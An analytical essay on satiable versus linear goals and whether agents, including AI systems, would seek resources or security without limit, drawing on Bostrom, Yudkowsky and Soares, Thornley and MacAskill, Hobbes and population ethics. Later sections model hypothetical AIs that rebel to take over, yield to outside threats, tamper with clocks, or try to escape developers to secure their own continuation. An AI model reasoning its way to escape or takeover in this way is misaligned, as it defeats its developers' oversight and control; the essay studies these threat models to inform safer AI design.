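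A very small amount of concern for a goal is therefore enough to secure it only if the competing goals also have diminishing returns. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about consumers' wish for cheap meat and slightly about farm animals. Once the economy is rich enough, they suggest, it may not matter how much she cares about the animals, so long as she cares "at least a tiny little bit". That works if cheaper meat adds less and less value as people grow richer. If it always added as much, a weak enough concern for animals would never change her decision. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point about chimpanzees, which are endangered although many people care about them. Humans already have plenty of land, but they can take the chimpanzees' forest as well, and they have uses for both.

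How the goals combine also matters. The mixed agent adds them, so it would give up only a fixed quantity of resources for x. Bostrom proposes multiplying them instead. Leaving out a tiny extra term, his formula for positive values is U₁(1 + γU₂), where U₁ may be unbounded, U₂ runs from 0 to 1 and γ sets the importance of U₂. If γ is 0.1, raising U₂ from 0 to 1 increases the value of whatever the agent gets from U₁ by 10 per cent. If U₁ is linear, the agent would give up as much as an eleventh of its resources for this, however much it had. A bounded goal can therefore be worth a fixed share of an insatiable agent's resources. The sum-of-goals argument assumes that goals add, but people and AI systems need not combine goals that way.

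### If every goal fills up

An agent may have no linear goal at all, but this requires every one of its goals to saturate. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is less likely the more complicated an AI's goals are. If an agent had fifty goals, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of never saturating, the chance that at least one never saturates would be 64 per cent. But the chances may not be independent. If the agent's goals all saturate because of how its brain or its training works, adding more goals of the same kind adds little risk.

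*Risk-Averse AIs* proposes using this by training the AI's attitude to resources in general. Resources can buy paperclips or almost anything else, so a rational AI with accurate beliefs that values paperclips linearly would also value resources linearly. Training it to value resources differently would have to change its values, its beliefs or its rationality. *Risk-Averse AIs* guesses that its values would change, because changing its beliefs or rationality would make it perform badly elsewhere. That is plausible, but the mixed agent's behaviour at $100,000 suggests how the training might seem to have worked when it hadn't.

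A goal with an upper limit can still act like a linear one if the limit is high enough. Salamon, in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, describes AIs that value copies of some genome, up to a maximum of n. If n is small, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10 per cent chance of the whole. If n is as many copies as the universe could hold, it prefers the gamble. For diminishing marginal utility to limit the agent's pursuit of resources, each of its goals must therefore reach its limit with fairly few resources. Shulman, in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, is optimistic about this, arguing that very different goals lead to caution about resources except in a narrow class of cases.

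The wish to improve the world, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as insatiable, might run out, since it could be a long list of jobs that each end. The sum-of-goals argument depends on the undefended assumption that human concern for others is linear on reflection, which is a separate question.

### If rules hold the linear goal back

An agent may have a linear goal and still refuse to pursue it by certain means. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends that respect for rules, laws and instructions constrain any concern an AI has for welfare. For this to work, the rules must limit what the agent may do, rather than being just one more thing it values. If breaking a rule lowers the mixed agent's utility by 50 points, the agent will break it to gain anything over 50,000 extra units. If the agent never considers options that break the rule, it will follow the rule however many units it could gain by breaking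 it.

Even then, rules about means don't limit how much the agent wants. A philanthropist who would never steal may still work to exhaustion and give away everything she earns. She spends like a maximiser and never stops acquiring, but she isn't dangerous in the way people fear an AI might be. Anyone who makes this reply therefore gives up the claim that the agent has enough, and relies on the agent's rules to cover every harmful shortcut it might think of.

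Other people can also restrict what an agent can do. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith envisions controlling both AIs' motivations and their options. Limiting an AI's options leaves only small prizes within its reach, and a mixed agent with something to lose turns those down.

### If the agent would rather rest

The agent may also prefer to avoid effort. Suppose the effort of gathering each unit of resources subtracts 0.002 points. The agent will gather about 10.8 units for x and then stop, because a unit of y adds only 0.001 points. It then behaves much like a person who has enough. But if the effort subtracts less than 0.001 points per unit, the agent will gather resources without limit.

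Yudkowsky and Soares think that greater intelligence would reduce the effort required in just this way. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* they observe that many people who seem lazy will eagerly grab resources in a board game, and that few of them have ever had an easy way to win a billion dollars. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* they describe asking people who claimed to have no great ambitions whether they would consider using a friendly genie to wipe out malaria. The question is a good one, but a yes shows less than they want it to. Someone who would make that wish has a desire that the effort involved had kept her from pursuing, but wiping out malaria is a task that can be finished, and she might then wish for nothing more.

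Another example is a lazy person who sees a chance to create a hard-working servant. If building the servant takes the mixed agent 10 points of effort, and the servant then works without further effort from the agent, building it is worthwhile because it brings in 10,000 units for y. *Can we just make it lazy?* concludes that an AI content with doing just enough would not stay that way, since it would have no objection to building a harder worker or curing its own laziness.

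So the wish for ease protects others only if effort stays burdensome and the agent also dislikes having someone or something else work on its behalf. Few people seem to mind that. AI developers also have good reason to remove any dislike of work from their systems. *Risk-Averse AIs* says that rich people work less because effort is burdensome, and suggests training AIs to work equally hard however much they have.

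Yudkowsky and Soares call the sum of goals a simplification of the reason their case rests on, which is harder to explain. A mind built to push towards an outcome, they argue, is simpler and more stable than one built to push a little and then stop. They consider this a recurring lesson of research on the problem. It is a prediction about how training shapes minds, and the arithmetic of the mixed agent neither supports nor refutes it.

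### What patience adds

An agent can value the future as much as the present without having a linear goal. If an extra unit adds nothing in any year, it adds nothing to the total, whatever weight ρ gives to each year. An agent whose satisfaction approaches a ceiling may keep saving forever, as the exponential agent did in Ramsey's model. But if the prize must be spent this year, the agent will still turn down every even bet that risks all it needs for the year.

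Patience can greatly strengthen an existing linear goal. At a return of 4 per cent, compounded continuously, one unit becomes 100,000 units in 288 years. Spent on y, those units would be worth 100 points, while the first unit spent on x today brings only about 63. A fully patient mixed agent with more than 288 years ahead of it would therefore spend nothing on x now, unless it needed x to survive. If it discounted the future at 4 per cent, it would gain nothing by waiting and would fund x every year. Bostrom and colleagues expect patience to become more common if people can greatly extend their lives, because more of them would hope to live to enjoy distant benefits. Any linear goals those people had would then weigh more in their decisions.

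Impatience could also restrain an AI whose goals can never be fully satisfied. Salamon mentions designing an AI that cares so much about the next second's reward that it never plans an escape, though she warns that it might tamper with its clock.

A fully patient agent values each good year as much as the last, so it values resources in proportion to the good years they add to its life. Suppose the agent needs 10 units a year and lives off a store that doesn't grow. A store of 1,000 units lasts a century and a store of 2,000 lasts two, so the agent values the store in proportion to its size, even though it never wants more than 10 units in any year. The value of a larger store would level off if the agent's life had a fixed length, or if the store grew enough to last forever. Using resources for protection can add years in the same way, as long as each further unit lengthens the agent's expected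 life.

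## Security when some risk always remains

An agent with modest wants may keep acquiring more to protect what it already has. Thomas Hobbes made this argument in chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), where he attributed to all people "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He thought that even a man content with moderate power may be unable to secure it without getting more.

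Having satisfied his wants or being patient does not obviously restrain such a man. He may already have all he wants to enjoy, and the more he cares about the future, the more years he has to protect. Hobbes's main example is kings, who have the most power and still work to secure it with laws at home and wars abroad. But he added that once a king has done this, a new desire follows, such as for fame, ease or admiration for his skill in some art. So even in Hobbes's account, a king seems to reach a point where he would rather do something else than make himself safer.

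Writers on AI have described agents that never reach that point. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an AI whose only goal is to make a fixed number of paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, an online guide to one of the book's chapters, uses the number ten. Even with a goal this small, the AI can't rule out that it has miscounted or that its memory of making the paperclips is false, so it always does slightly better by checking again than by stopping.

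In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that only wants a particular car to be painted red. It could use more energy to make surer that the car was red, then build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. They argue that if an AI is never certain it has reached its goal, it will prefer to use the universe's resources to raise its confidence by tiny amounts. They also argue that if it wants to defend something until the end of time, it will prefer to build defences against distant aliens who might arrive millions of years from now.

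In both cases, more effort can reduce the chance of failure but never remove it. How much effort an agent would make depends on how far it lowers that chance and what else the agent could do with its resources.

### One danger

Diminishing marginal utility does less to limit the pursuit of security than one might expect. In the standard theory of choice under risk, an agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability. Cutting the chance of losing something from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent is therefore worth as much as cutting it from 10.1 to 10 per cent. Even an agent with a ceiling on its utility gains as much from the last tenth of a percentage point of safety as from the first. If it stops seeking more safety, that is usually because the last tenth takes more resources to achieve.

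Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of losing something worth 100 points of utility. Each 1 per cent of its resources that it spends on protection halves the danger, and each 1 per cent that it spends on anything else brings 0.01 points. If it spends s per cent on protection, its expected utility is

100 × (1 − 0.1/2^s) + 0.01 × (100 − s).

The first 1 per cent of resources spent on security removes a 5 per cent chance of loss, which is worth 5 points. The same resources would bring 0.01 points elsewhere. The tenth 1 per cent spent on security is worth slightly less than that, so the agent stops at about 9.4 per cent and accepts the remaining chance of loss, called the residual risk.

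| Worth of the protected thing | Resources spent on protection | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.4% | 1 in 6,900 |
| 100,000 | 19.4% | 1 in 6.9 million |
| 100 million | 29.4% | 1 in 6.9 billion |

Making the thing a thousand times as valuable adds only about 10 percentage points to the share of resources the agent spends on it, because ten halvings cut a risk about a thousandfold. The thing would have to be more than a billion billion billion times as valuable before the agent spent everything on it.

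But if its resources have no other valuable use, the agent puts them all into protection. The paperclip counter and the owner of the red car do this because each has only one goal. An agent with many goals also puts everything left over into protection if its other goals are easy to satisfy. If 5 per cent of its resources satisfies every other want, it puts the remaining 95 per cent into protection, even though all but the first few per cent of that reduces the risk by amounts too small to notice. An agent whose other wants are easily satisfied therefore puts more into security than one whose other wants take a lot of resources.

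Even a very weak alternative use for resources is enough to stop the agent from putting everything into protection. If each 1 per cent of resources used elsewhere added only a trillionth of a point, protection would get 43 per cent of the total. A slight dislike of effort would have the same effect. Yudkowsky and Soares's two arguments therefore apply only to an AI that has almost no other use for its resources and can gather and use them with almost no effort. A superintelligence might meet those conditions, but a person doesn't if they could spend the evening with friends instead of checking the locks again.

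The model also makes an optimistic assumption about how well protection works. Suppose instead that the risk is 10 per cent divided by 1 + s, so that each further halving takes about twice as much spending as the one before. The agent then spends 31 per cent of its resources on protection, or 99 per cent if the thing it protects is ten times as valuable. But the agent has no reason to spend anything on risk that can't be reduced. So the fact that some risk always remains doesn't imply that an agent will always work to reduce it.

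### A danger that returns every year

Most things that people want to keep face a new risk every year. Let the hazard rate, h, be the chance per year of losing such a thing. If h stays constant, an agent can expect to keep the thing for 1/h years. A fully patient agent values the thing's security in proportion to 1/h. An agent that discounts the future at rate ρ values it in proportion to 1/(h + ρ), the expected number of secure years after discounting.

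| Hazard rate | Secure years, ρ = 0 | Discounted secure years, ρ = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 33 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 48 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 50 |

Halving the hazard from 1 to 0.5 per cent doubles the patient agent's total from 100 years to 200, and further reductions can raise it without limit. The impatient agent's total rises only from 33 years to 40, and discounting keeps it from passing 50, however low the hazard falls.

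The patient agent will also gamble for security. It prefers a 50 per cent chance of a thousand secure years, with no secure years otherwise, to a guaranteed hundred, because it values the gamble at 500 years. The agent with a ρ of 2 per cent prefers the guarantee, which it values at 43 discounted years, to the gamble, which it values at 25. The patient agent therefore behaves like a maximiser in this one respect, however little it wants in any one year.

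Suppose each agent divides its resources between safety and enjoyment. The hazard starts at 1 per cent, each 1 per cent of resources spent on safety halves it, and enjoyment each year is proportional to what is left. The agent with a ρ of 2 per cent would spend 5 per cent of its resources on safety, and the fully patient agent would spend 98.6 per cent. The patient agent spends so much because another 1 per cent always doubles its expected life, which outweighs the enjoyment lost each year until it has very few resources left.

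This extreme result requires the hazard to fall without limit. If a tenth of the original hazard can't be reduced, so that the agent always faces at least a 0.1 per cent chance of loss each year, it spends only 9 per cent on safety. A hazard that nothing can reduce has the same effect as a discount rate, as it did for Ramsey's community facing extinction, so it leads a patient agent to spend less on safety. Human beings probably do face such a minimum hazard, but it might be much lower for an AI that could keep copies of itself in many distant places.

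### Enough secure years

An agent that doesn't discount the future might still feel that the first secure century matters more than the tenth. Suppose it values a secure period of T years at

1 − e^(−T/τ),

where τ is a number of years that sets how quickly the value levels off. If τ is 50, then 50 secure years take the agent 63 per cent of the way to its ceiling, and 200 years take it 98 per cent of the way. This is ordinary diminishing marginal utility, applied to years instead of money.

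An agent that discounts at rate ρ values the same period at (1 − e^(−ρT))/ρ. If ρ equals 1/τ, this is the first formula multiplied by τ, which doesn't change the agent's choices. A patient agent with a τ of 50 and an impatient one with a ρ of 2 per cent therefore make the same choice, at the start, between any two gambles over how long their security will last. Those choices can't show which explanation is right, whereas for money we could separate the two by changing the rate of return.

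The two agents can come to act differently as time passes. After two secure centuries, the impatient agent cares about the next fifty years as much as it cared about the first fifty. The other agent, if it counts the years already past, has 98 per cent of the value it could ever get from security. It would still choose between two prospects of future security as the impatient agent does, because the exponential formula keeps the same shape over time. But compared with pleasures that have kept their full value, further security now has only 1.8 per cent of its original weight. In the model with one danger, a fall of that size would reduce the share of resources devoted to protection from 9.4 to 3.7 per cent.

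If an agent counts the years it has already had, its concern for security can fall as they add up. Someone who says at ninety that she has had a good life and no longer needs to be so careful is reasoning a little like this, though she also has fewer years left to protect. An agent that looks only at the years ahead never gets closer to having enough, so its concern for security may be modest but never fades.

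### Saving against bad luck

People also protect themselves by saving, which economists call precautionary saving. Suppose a woman has $100,000 this year and will have either $50,000 or $150,000 next year, with equal chances. She is fully patient and earns no interest. If her income next year were certain to be $100,000, she would save nothing. With the uncertain income and an η of 2, a dollar in the bad year is worth four times as much to her as a dollar now, and a dollar in the good year is worth a little under half as much. On average, the first dollar she saves is worth 2.2 times as much to her as a dollar she spends now, so she saves about $15,000.

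Precautionary saving doesn't follow from concavity alone. If the woman's utility is quadratic, with a satiation point at $200,000 a year, her marginal utility falls in a straight line as her spending rises. The extra value of a dollar in the bad year then exactly offsets its lower value in the good one, and she saves nothing. Precautionary saving requires marginal utility to rise faster and faster as spending falls, which seems realistic for someone who might be unable to pay for food.

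Over an endless life, the effect of risk can be very large. Chamberlain and Wilson (2000), in *Optimal Intertemporal Consumption under Uncertainty*, studied a consumer who lives for ever, discounts the future and has a ceiling on her utility. If her long-run average return is above her discount rate, her spending eventually grows without limit. If the two rates are equal, her spending levels off when she knows her future income, but grows without limit with probability one when that income is random enough.

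In the last case, uncertainty reverses one of the results from Ramsey's model, where the agent with a ρ of 4 per cent and a return of 4 per cent kept its $3 million for ever. If that agent also had a sufficiently uncertain income and never reached a satiation point, its savings would grow without limit, even though it was impatient and its utility had a ceiling. Chamberlain and Wilson explain why its spending can't settle near any level. If it did, the agent's savings would eventually either fall too low to support that spending or grow far larger than it needed, in which case it should have been spending more. The agent can avoid both outcomes only if it can predict the total value of its future income almost exactly.

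They also report an earlier result by the economist Schechtman about a fully patient consumer who has a random income, earns no interest and can't borrow. As her life becomes very long, her spending settles at her average income, but she keeps accumulating savings without limit, much like the man Hobbes described.

These theorems describe what happens eventually, but not how long it takes. A person with forty working years might build up a sensible reserve and never show any sign of wanting more. A satiation point also changes the result. Once the agent that wants $200,000 a year has $5 million earning a safe 4 per cent, no fall in its other income can hurt it. Insurance would also reduce the reserve people need, since those whose bad years come at different times can cover one another's losses.

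### Safety in a rich society

If people have more left for protection once their other wants are met, the share of income they spend on safety should rise as they grow richer. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, argue that this explains much of the growth in American spending on health care. In their view, a rich person gains more from an extra year of life than from a third car or another television.

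In the simplest model, people don't discount the future, and lifetime utility is life expectancy multiplied by the utility of a year's consumption. Utility within a year has a ceiling, but each extra year adds its full utility to the total. Suppose η is 2, death counts as zero, and a year's utility is 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption. A person consuming 2 units a year would value an extra year of life at 2 units, or one year's consumption. At 4 units she would value it at 12, or three years' consumption, and at 8 units at 56, or seven years' consumption. Each time her consumption doubles, the amount she would pay for another year more than quadruples.

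The health share of American spending rose from 5.2 per cent in 1950 to 9.4 per cent in 1975 and 15.4 per cent in 2000, while life expectancy at birth rose from 68.2 to 76.9 years. Hall and Jones projected that the best share would probably pass 30 per cent by the middle of this century. They show that the share would be smaller but still grow if each added year of life were worth much less than the last, provided a 1 per cent longer life always raised lifetime utility by the same percentage.

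The limits of medicine could stop this growth. If nobody could live past 100 however much they spent, health spending would stop rising once people lived that long. Hall and Jones argue that the share of income spent on health rises if the value of extra consumption falls faster than the effectiveness of care. They judge from the data that effectiveness declines only slowly, so the share keeps growing.

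The model describes how much a society ought to spend on health given ordinary preferences, but actual spending may have risen for other reasons. New treatments are expensive, and health insurance may encourage people to overuse them. Hall and Jones reply that nobody has to use a treatment just because it exists, and that companies develop new treatments partly because people value longer lives. They also note that the share spent on health has risen in almost every advanced country, although these countries pay for care in very different ways. A quirk of American insurance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it comes from people having enough of other things.

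*Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016) extends the argument to technologies that save lives, such as vaccines and safer roads, and ones that threaten them, such as nuclear power and technologies that spread disease around the world. If the value of life rises faster than consumption, a rich society may do best to grow much more slowly than it could in return for more safety. A summary of this research, also called *Life and Growth*, puts American health spending at about 5 per cent of GDP in 1960 and more than 17 per cent in recent years. Even after this increase, most income goes to other things, so people in rich countries apparently still have uses for money that compete with staying alive.

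### When protection is dangerous

Hobbes saw that power can also make its owner less safe. Competition for riches and command leads to war, he wrote, because each competitor gets what he wants by killing, subduing or driving off the other. He thought that someone who fears oppression may either strike first or seek help from society, and that fear of death and love of ease lead people to obey a common power. A person under a government that keeps the peace can be fairly safe with little power of her own.

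Suppose we change the model with one danger so that other uses of resources are worth nothing, but each 1 per cent of resources that the agent spends on protection adds a hundredth of a percentage point to the danger, perhaps because it alarms the neighbours. The agent again stops at about 9.4 per cent. This time, making the protected thing more valuable doesn't change the agent's choice, because the added danger threatens that same thing. States that build up arms face a version of this problem.

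The restraint lasts only while the agent has to worry about how others will react. An agent powerful enough to remove its rivals might be safest if it did so. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI with satiable goals could see humans as a threat, because they might build a rival superintelligence. Hobbes's solution also requires a power stronger than anyone it protects. A person can rely on the police, but a state has no similar protector, and an AI more capable than everyone around it wouldn't have one either.

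### Ignoring small risks

People rarely treat a tiny chance of disaster as a reason for endless effort. If the agent facing one danger ignores any risk below one in a million, it needs no more than 17 per cent of its resources for protection, even if it has no other use for the rest.

A rule of ignoring very small probabilities is hard to apply consistently. A one-in-a-million chance of loss each day is about one in 2,700 each year, so the agent might ignore the danger when counting by the day but not when counting by the year. It could also divide one serious danger into many small ones and ignore them all. An agent that planned carefully might give up the rule for these reasons. Following the rule also would not show that the agent's wants had been satisfied, because the rule only limits which probabilities the agent takes seriously.

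The goal could instead be to keep a risk below some threshold. Someone might want the chance of losing her house to be below 0.1 per cent and have no wish to reduce it further. In the model, reducing that chance from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent takes 6.6 per cent of the agent's resources. Such a goal has a satiation point for safety, but it departs from the standard theory, in which every reduction in the risk of a bad outcome is worth something.

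The goal also has to be one that lets the agent stop checking. If the agent wants to be certain that its risk is below 0.1 per cent, it has the same problem as the owner of the red car, because it can always check its estimate again. It can stop if it wants only that its best estimate, after reasonable checking, is below 0.1 per cent. Many people seem to want something like this when they lock the door and go to bed. But an agent with this goal must also care about estimating honestly, or it could meet the goal by not looking for dangers.

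### Softening a disaster

So far the agent has either kept the protected thing or lost it completely. But many disasters are partial, and an agent may be able to soften one that it can't prevent. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill use this possibility to answer a worry about their proposal. The worry is that an AI with strongly diminishing marginal utility might try to take over the world to prevent very bad outcomes, because it would care a great deal about avoiding them.

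In one example, an AI likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. Its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01p), where p is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red. Utility stays below 1 but has no lower limit, and 2,000 red paperclips and no blue ones would give the AI a utility of about minus 485 million. The AI would give up a nearly certain gain of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that outcome.

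Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will make 2,000 red paperclips. If the AI rebels, it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over and preventing this, so the chance of catastrophe falls to 10 per cent. If it cooperates, the chance stays at 20 per cent, but there is a 51 per cent chance that its developers will pay it enough to make 394 blue paperclips. The AI cooperates, even though rebellion looks safer.

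This happens because a few hundred blue paperclips remove most of the harm as the AI measures it. Each additional 100 red paperclips multiplies the harm by about 2.7, so making 394 blue ones cuts it by 98 per cent. If the AI cooperates, it faces a 9.8 per cent chance of the full catastrophe and a 10.2 per cent chance of the softened one. Together these are about as bad as a 9.998 per cent chance of the full catastrophe, which is slightly better than 10 per cent. The margin is thin because 394 is close to the smallest number of blue paperclips that works, and a larger number would widen it. Thornley and MacAskill conclude that such an AI cares almost as much about mitigating a catastrophe as about preventing it, so it will usually choose mitigation when that is more likely than prevention.

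They also acknowledge that an AI that cares this much about catastrophes might disobey an instruction that made one slightly more likely. If it wanted only human welfare, it might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out some worse fate. Paying the AI helps here as well. If it is at least 50 per cent sure that it could receive and spend its pay during a catastrophe, it will follow instructions that double the risk, and at 90 per cent it will tolerate roughly a tenfold increase. But when the original risk is very low, an instruction could multiply it by 1,000, and the AI would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure to obey.

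The argument depends heavily on the shape of the AI's utility function and on the assumption that money still helps after the disaster. If the catastrophe were the AI's own destruction, or defeat in a war that left the winner with everything, money might not make the outcome any less bad. The AI would then rebel, because rebelling would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 10 per cent.

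Even a threat that isn't very credible can move an AI that is desperate to avoid the worst outcome. Suppose a foreign power secretly tells the AI to help it or suffer a disaster that nothing could mitigate. The AI may think the threat is probably a bluff, or a test by its developers. But if it cares about little besides avoiding the disaster, it will comply as long as refusing makes the disaster even slightly more likely than complying does.

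The developers can resist such threats if they can make mitigation depend on what the AI does. Suppose the adversary has a 0.2 per cent chance of carrying out the threat if the AI refuses and a 0.1 per cent chance if it complies. If the AI refuses and reports the threat, its developers help it recover, and mitigation fails only 10 per cent of the time. If it complies, mitigation fails 90 per cent of the time. The chance of an unmitigated disaster is then 0.02 per cent after refusal and 0.09 per cent after compliance, so the AI refuses. The developers have an advantage because they can watch the AI more closely than an outsider can and build a record of keeping their promises. They have no such advantage if the adversary threatens something they could not undo.

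The developers are also a danger to the AI, since they might cut off its resources through error, neglect or a change of policy. Suppose the chance of this is 1 per cent a year, and that an attempt to escape would fail 10 per cent of the time but would reduce the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent if it succeeded. A patient AI that wanted as many secure years as possible would expect 100 if it stayed and 900 if it tried to escape, so it would try.

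An AI with the exponential utility that Thornley and MacAskill recommend would stay, even if it gave full weight to the future. Suppose its developers pay it $10 a day and it values its total pay at 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is in dollars. After T days this is 1 − e^(−0.1T), the formula for a secure period with a τ of ten days. The AI therefore acts as though it discounted the future at 10 per cent a day. Staying gives it 99.97 per cent of its maximum utility. Trying to escape gives it at most 90 per cent, even if life after escape would be perfect, because the attempt might fail.

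## Arguments about which values are linear on reflection

A rich agent with even a weak linear concern can end up devoting nearly all its resources to it, so it matters whether people have such concerns. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the wish to improve the world is one. But people can misjudge whether their own values are linear. Someone might feel that a thousand deaths are hardly worse than a hundred, then change her mind when she thinks about the other nine hundred people. Her values on reflection are those she would still hold after learning the relevant facts and working out what her views imply.

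### Comfort and rank

Keynes divided human needs into two classes in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). We feel absolute needs regardless of other people's situation, and relative needs only if satisfying them makes us feel superior to others. Keynes predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high in a century, and that absolute needs might then be satisfied. He expected that people would work perhaps fifteen hours a week, largely because they would be unhappy with nothing to do.

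Keynes used "satisfied" to mean that people would rather put their energy into something other than economic gain. This is a weaker condition than reaching a satiation point, since it includes someone who would enjoy a softer mattress, but not enough to work an extra evening for it. Most bodily needs probably have satiation points, though. A person can eat only so much dinner, and there is no reason to think she is making a mistake when she stops. Pleasure is a harder case, because a person who wants as many pleasant years as possible may value the hundredth as much as the first.

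Keynes thought that the need to be better off than others might be insatiable, since it rises with the general level of wealth. Whether it is insatiable depends on what the person wants. Someone who wants to be the richest person in town can achieve that, and more money then adds nothing unless a rival catches up. But if two neighbours each want to be 10 per cent richer than the other, neither can ever stop. If both start with 100 units and they take turns moving 10 per cent ahead, the leader will have almost 12,000 after fifty turns. To an observer, both would seem to value wealth linearly, though the leader would refuse most gambles and the runner-up might accept very poor ones. A concern with rank would be linear only if the person valued her lead in proportion to its size, without limit.

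Reflection seems more likely to weaken the love of money as a possession than to make it linear. Keynes expected people to come to see this love as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity".

### Principles that people can fully meet

The philosopher Joseph Raz went further in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), claiming that all the ideals at the foundation of morality and politics are satiable. Edward (2022) explains in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?* that people can meet a satiable principle completely but could always satisfy an insatiable one further. Raz held that the principle of making people happy is satiable, that the principle of maximising pleasure is not, and that utilitarians had confused the two. He admitted that he could support his sweeping claim only by showing that it held for one popular candidate principle.

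His example depends on which people the principle covers. If it covers only people who already exist, the work is finished once they are all happy, but if it also tells us to create new happy people, the work has no obvious end.

Edward objects that Raz's later work on rescue contradicts the claim. Raz considered a lifeguard who can save either three swimmers on one side or two on the other. He argued that the lifeguard has reason to save all five, and should save the three because that comes closer to doing so. Edward replies that anyone who accepts impossible demands like this must be open to insatiable principles too. That doesn't seem to follow, because a demand that can't be met today may still have a limit. One lifeguard can't save all five swimmers, but two could, and then there would be nobody left to save.

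The example also shows that a value can be linear up to a limit. Each swimmer's life counts equally, so the fifth rescue adds as much value as the first, but there are only five swimmers to save.

### Particular people and projects

Many of the things people care about most are not quantities. A mother wants her children to be safe, and villagers want a certain forest to stand. Planting a second forest elsewhere doesn't make the first any safer. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* describes a similar division among philosophers who think that preventing human extinction has special importance. Some point to the huge number of flourishing lives the future could contain. Others say we should conserve valuable things that already exist, including humanity, and this aim gives no reason to make humanity larger.

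Concerns of this kind can still take a lot of resources if the thing needs protection forever. They can also spread. Keynes made fun of the "purposive" man who does not love his cat but only his cat's kittens, and then only the kittens' kittens. He quoted a scene from Lewis Carroll in which a tailor comes to collect £2,000. The debt doubles every year, so the tailor agrees to wait for £4,000, and by the same reasoning he will wait until he dies. The patient linear agent in Ramsey's model likewise never finds a good time to start spending.

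A mother may care about her descendants in the same way. If she and each of her descendants have two children, she will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation. She may only want whatever descendants she has to do well, which limits her concern in each generation, or she may care about their number and want as many as possible.

Knowledge and achievement are harder to classify as linear or concave. A mathematician who wants to know whether a conjecture is true gains less from a second proof than from the first. Someone who wants to understand as much as possible can keep learning, but if she learns the most important things first, later discoveries will matter less to her. Even a being that never felt bored might eventually run out of interesting things to learn, though nobody knows how far off that point is. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay by William MacAskill and Fin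 Moorhouse on how good the future could be, suggests that the limits of artistic achievement and friendship may lie far beyond anything humans have experienced. These values are therefore probably concave, but their limits could be very high.

### The worth of one more life

The number of good lives is the most plausible candidate for a linear human value. *Population Ethics*, an online guide, distinguishes the total view, which judges a population by its total well-being, from the average view, which uses the average. On the total view, each additional life of a given quality adds as much value as the first.

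The main argument for linearity is that the worth of one life does not seem to depend on how many others exist. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, retells an example from the philosopher James Hudson. Suppose you could create a hermit who would have a good life, worth 10, and never meet anyone. Suppose also that the only other people ever to live were a hundred ancient Egyptians. If their lives were worth 50 each, the hermit lowers the average from 50 to 49.6. If their lives were worth 2 each, he raises it. The view that we should maximize average welfare therefore makes creating him wrong in the first case and right in the second, although the Egyptians died thousands of years ago and have nothing to do with him. If that is absurd, it seems that we should ignore unaffected people when we judge a new life. Each good life then adds the same amount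 of value, however many there are.

The hermit's life is equally good for him in both cases, but this doesn't settle how much better it makes the world. In *Value and population size* (1983), Hurka argued that population increases have more value when the population is small. As Sider reports, Hurka drew on the way people treat endangered species, going to great lengths to save the last few members but taking much less trouble over one animal among millions. The comparison is suggestive, but a tiger's life is presumably as good for the tiger whether there are fifty others or fifty thousand. People may be trying to save the species itself rather than placing a higher value on each tiger's life.

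Hurka's theory multiplies average well-being by a number that rises with the population but levels off. For illustration, let the value of a world be

average well-being × N/(1 + N/10),

where N is the population in billions. The second factor can never pass 10. A billion people with lives worth 100 give the world a value of 91. If everyone's life is worth only 1, the world's value stays below 10 however many people there are.

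This avoids what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, for any population with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. For example, 101 billion people with a welfare of 1 each would be better than a billion people with a welfare of 100 each.

But Hurka's theory also has the odd result that adding people with good lives can make the world worse, even if nobody else is affected. By his formula, a hundred billion people with lives worth 100 have a value of 909, and adding ten billion people with good lives worth 50 lowers it to 875. Hurka accepted this, but Hudson thought it ruined every compromise between the total and average views.

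Sider showed that Hudson was wrong about that. Sider's theory ranks people with good lives from best off to worst off, counts the first life in full, and gives each later one slightly less weight. Adding a good life always improves the world, but the total value of lives of any given quality has a ceiling. If each person counts for about 1 per cent less than the one before, no number of equally good lives can be worth more than 101 times the first. Sider didn't endorse the theory, because it has extreme implications for distributive justice. It gives the best-off person the most weight, so moving well-being from the worst off to the best off counts as an improvement. It also fails a version of the hermit test with two hermits, since the Egyptians affect how much weight each hermit gets.

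### A crowded universe

Suppose that each further life really does add less to the world than the one before. People might still have to act as if their concern were linear, because a great many lives exist that they can't affect. Let N be the number of those lives, n the number that a choice could add, and v the value of the total. Then

v(N + n) ≈ v(N) + n·v′(N),

where v′(N) is marginal utility at N. A small enough piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so when N is vast, each life that we can add is worth about as much as the next.

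A planner might value the square root of the number of good lives. She can secure a million more lives, or take a bet with an even chance of adding a larger number and an even chance of adding none. The table shows how large that number must be for her to prefer the bet. For a planner with a linear concern, the threshold would always be 2 million.

| Good lives that exist anyway | Prize needed |
|---|---|
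| None | 4 million |
| 1 million | 2.34 million |
| 10 million | 2.05 million |
| 100 million | 2.005 million |
| 1 trillion | 2.000 million |

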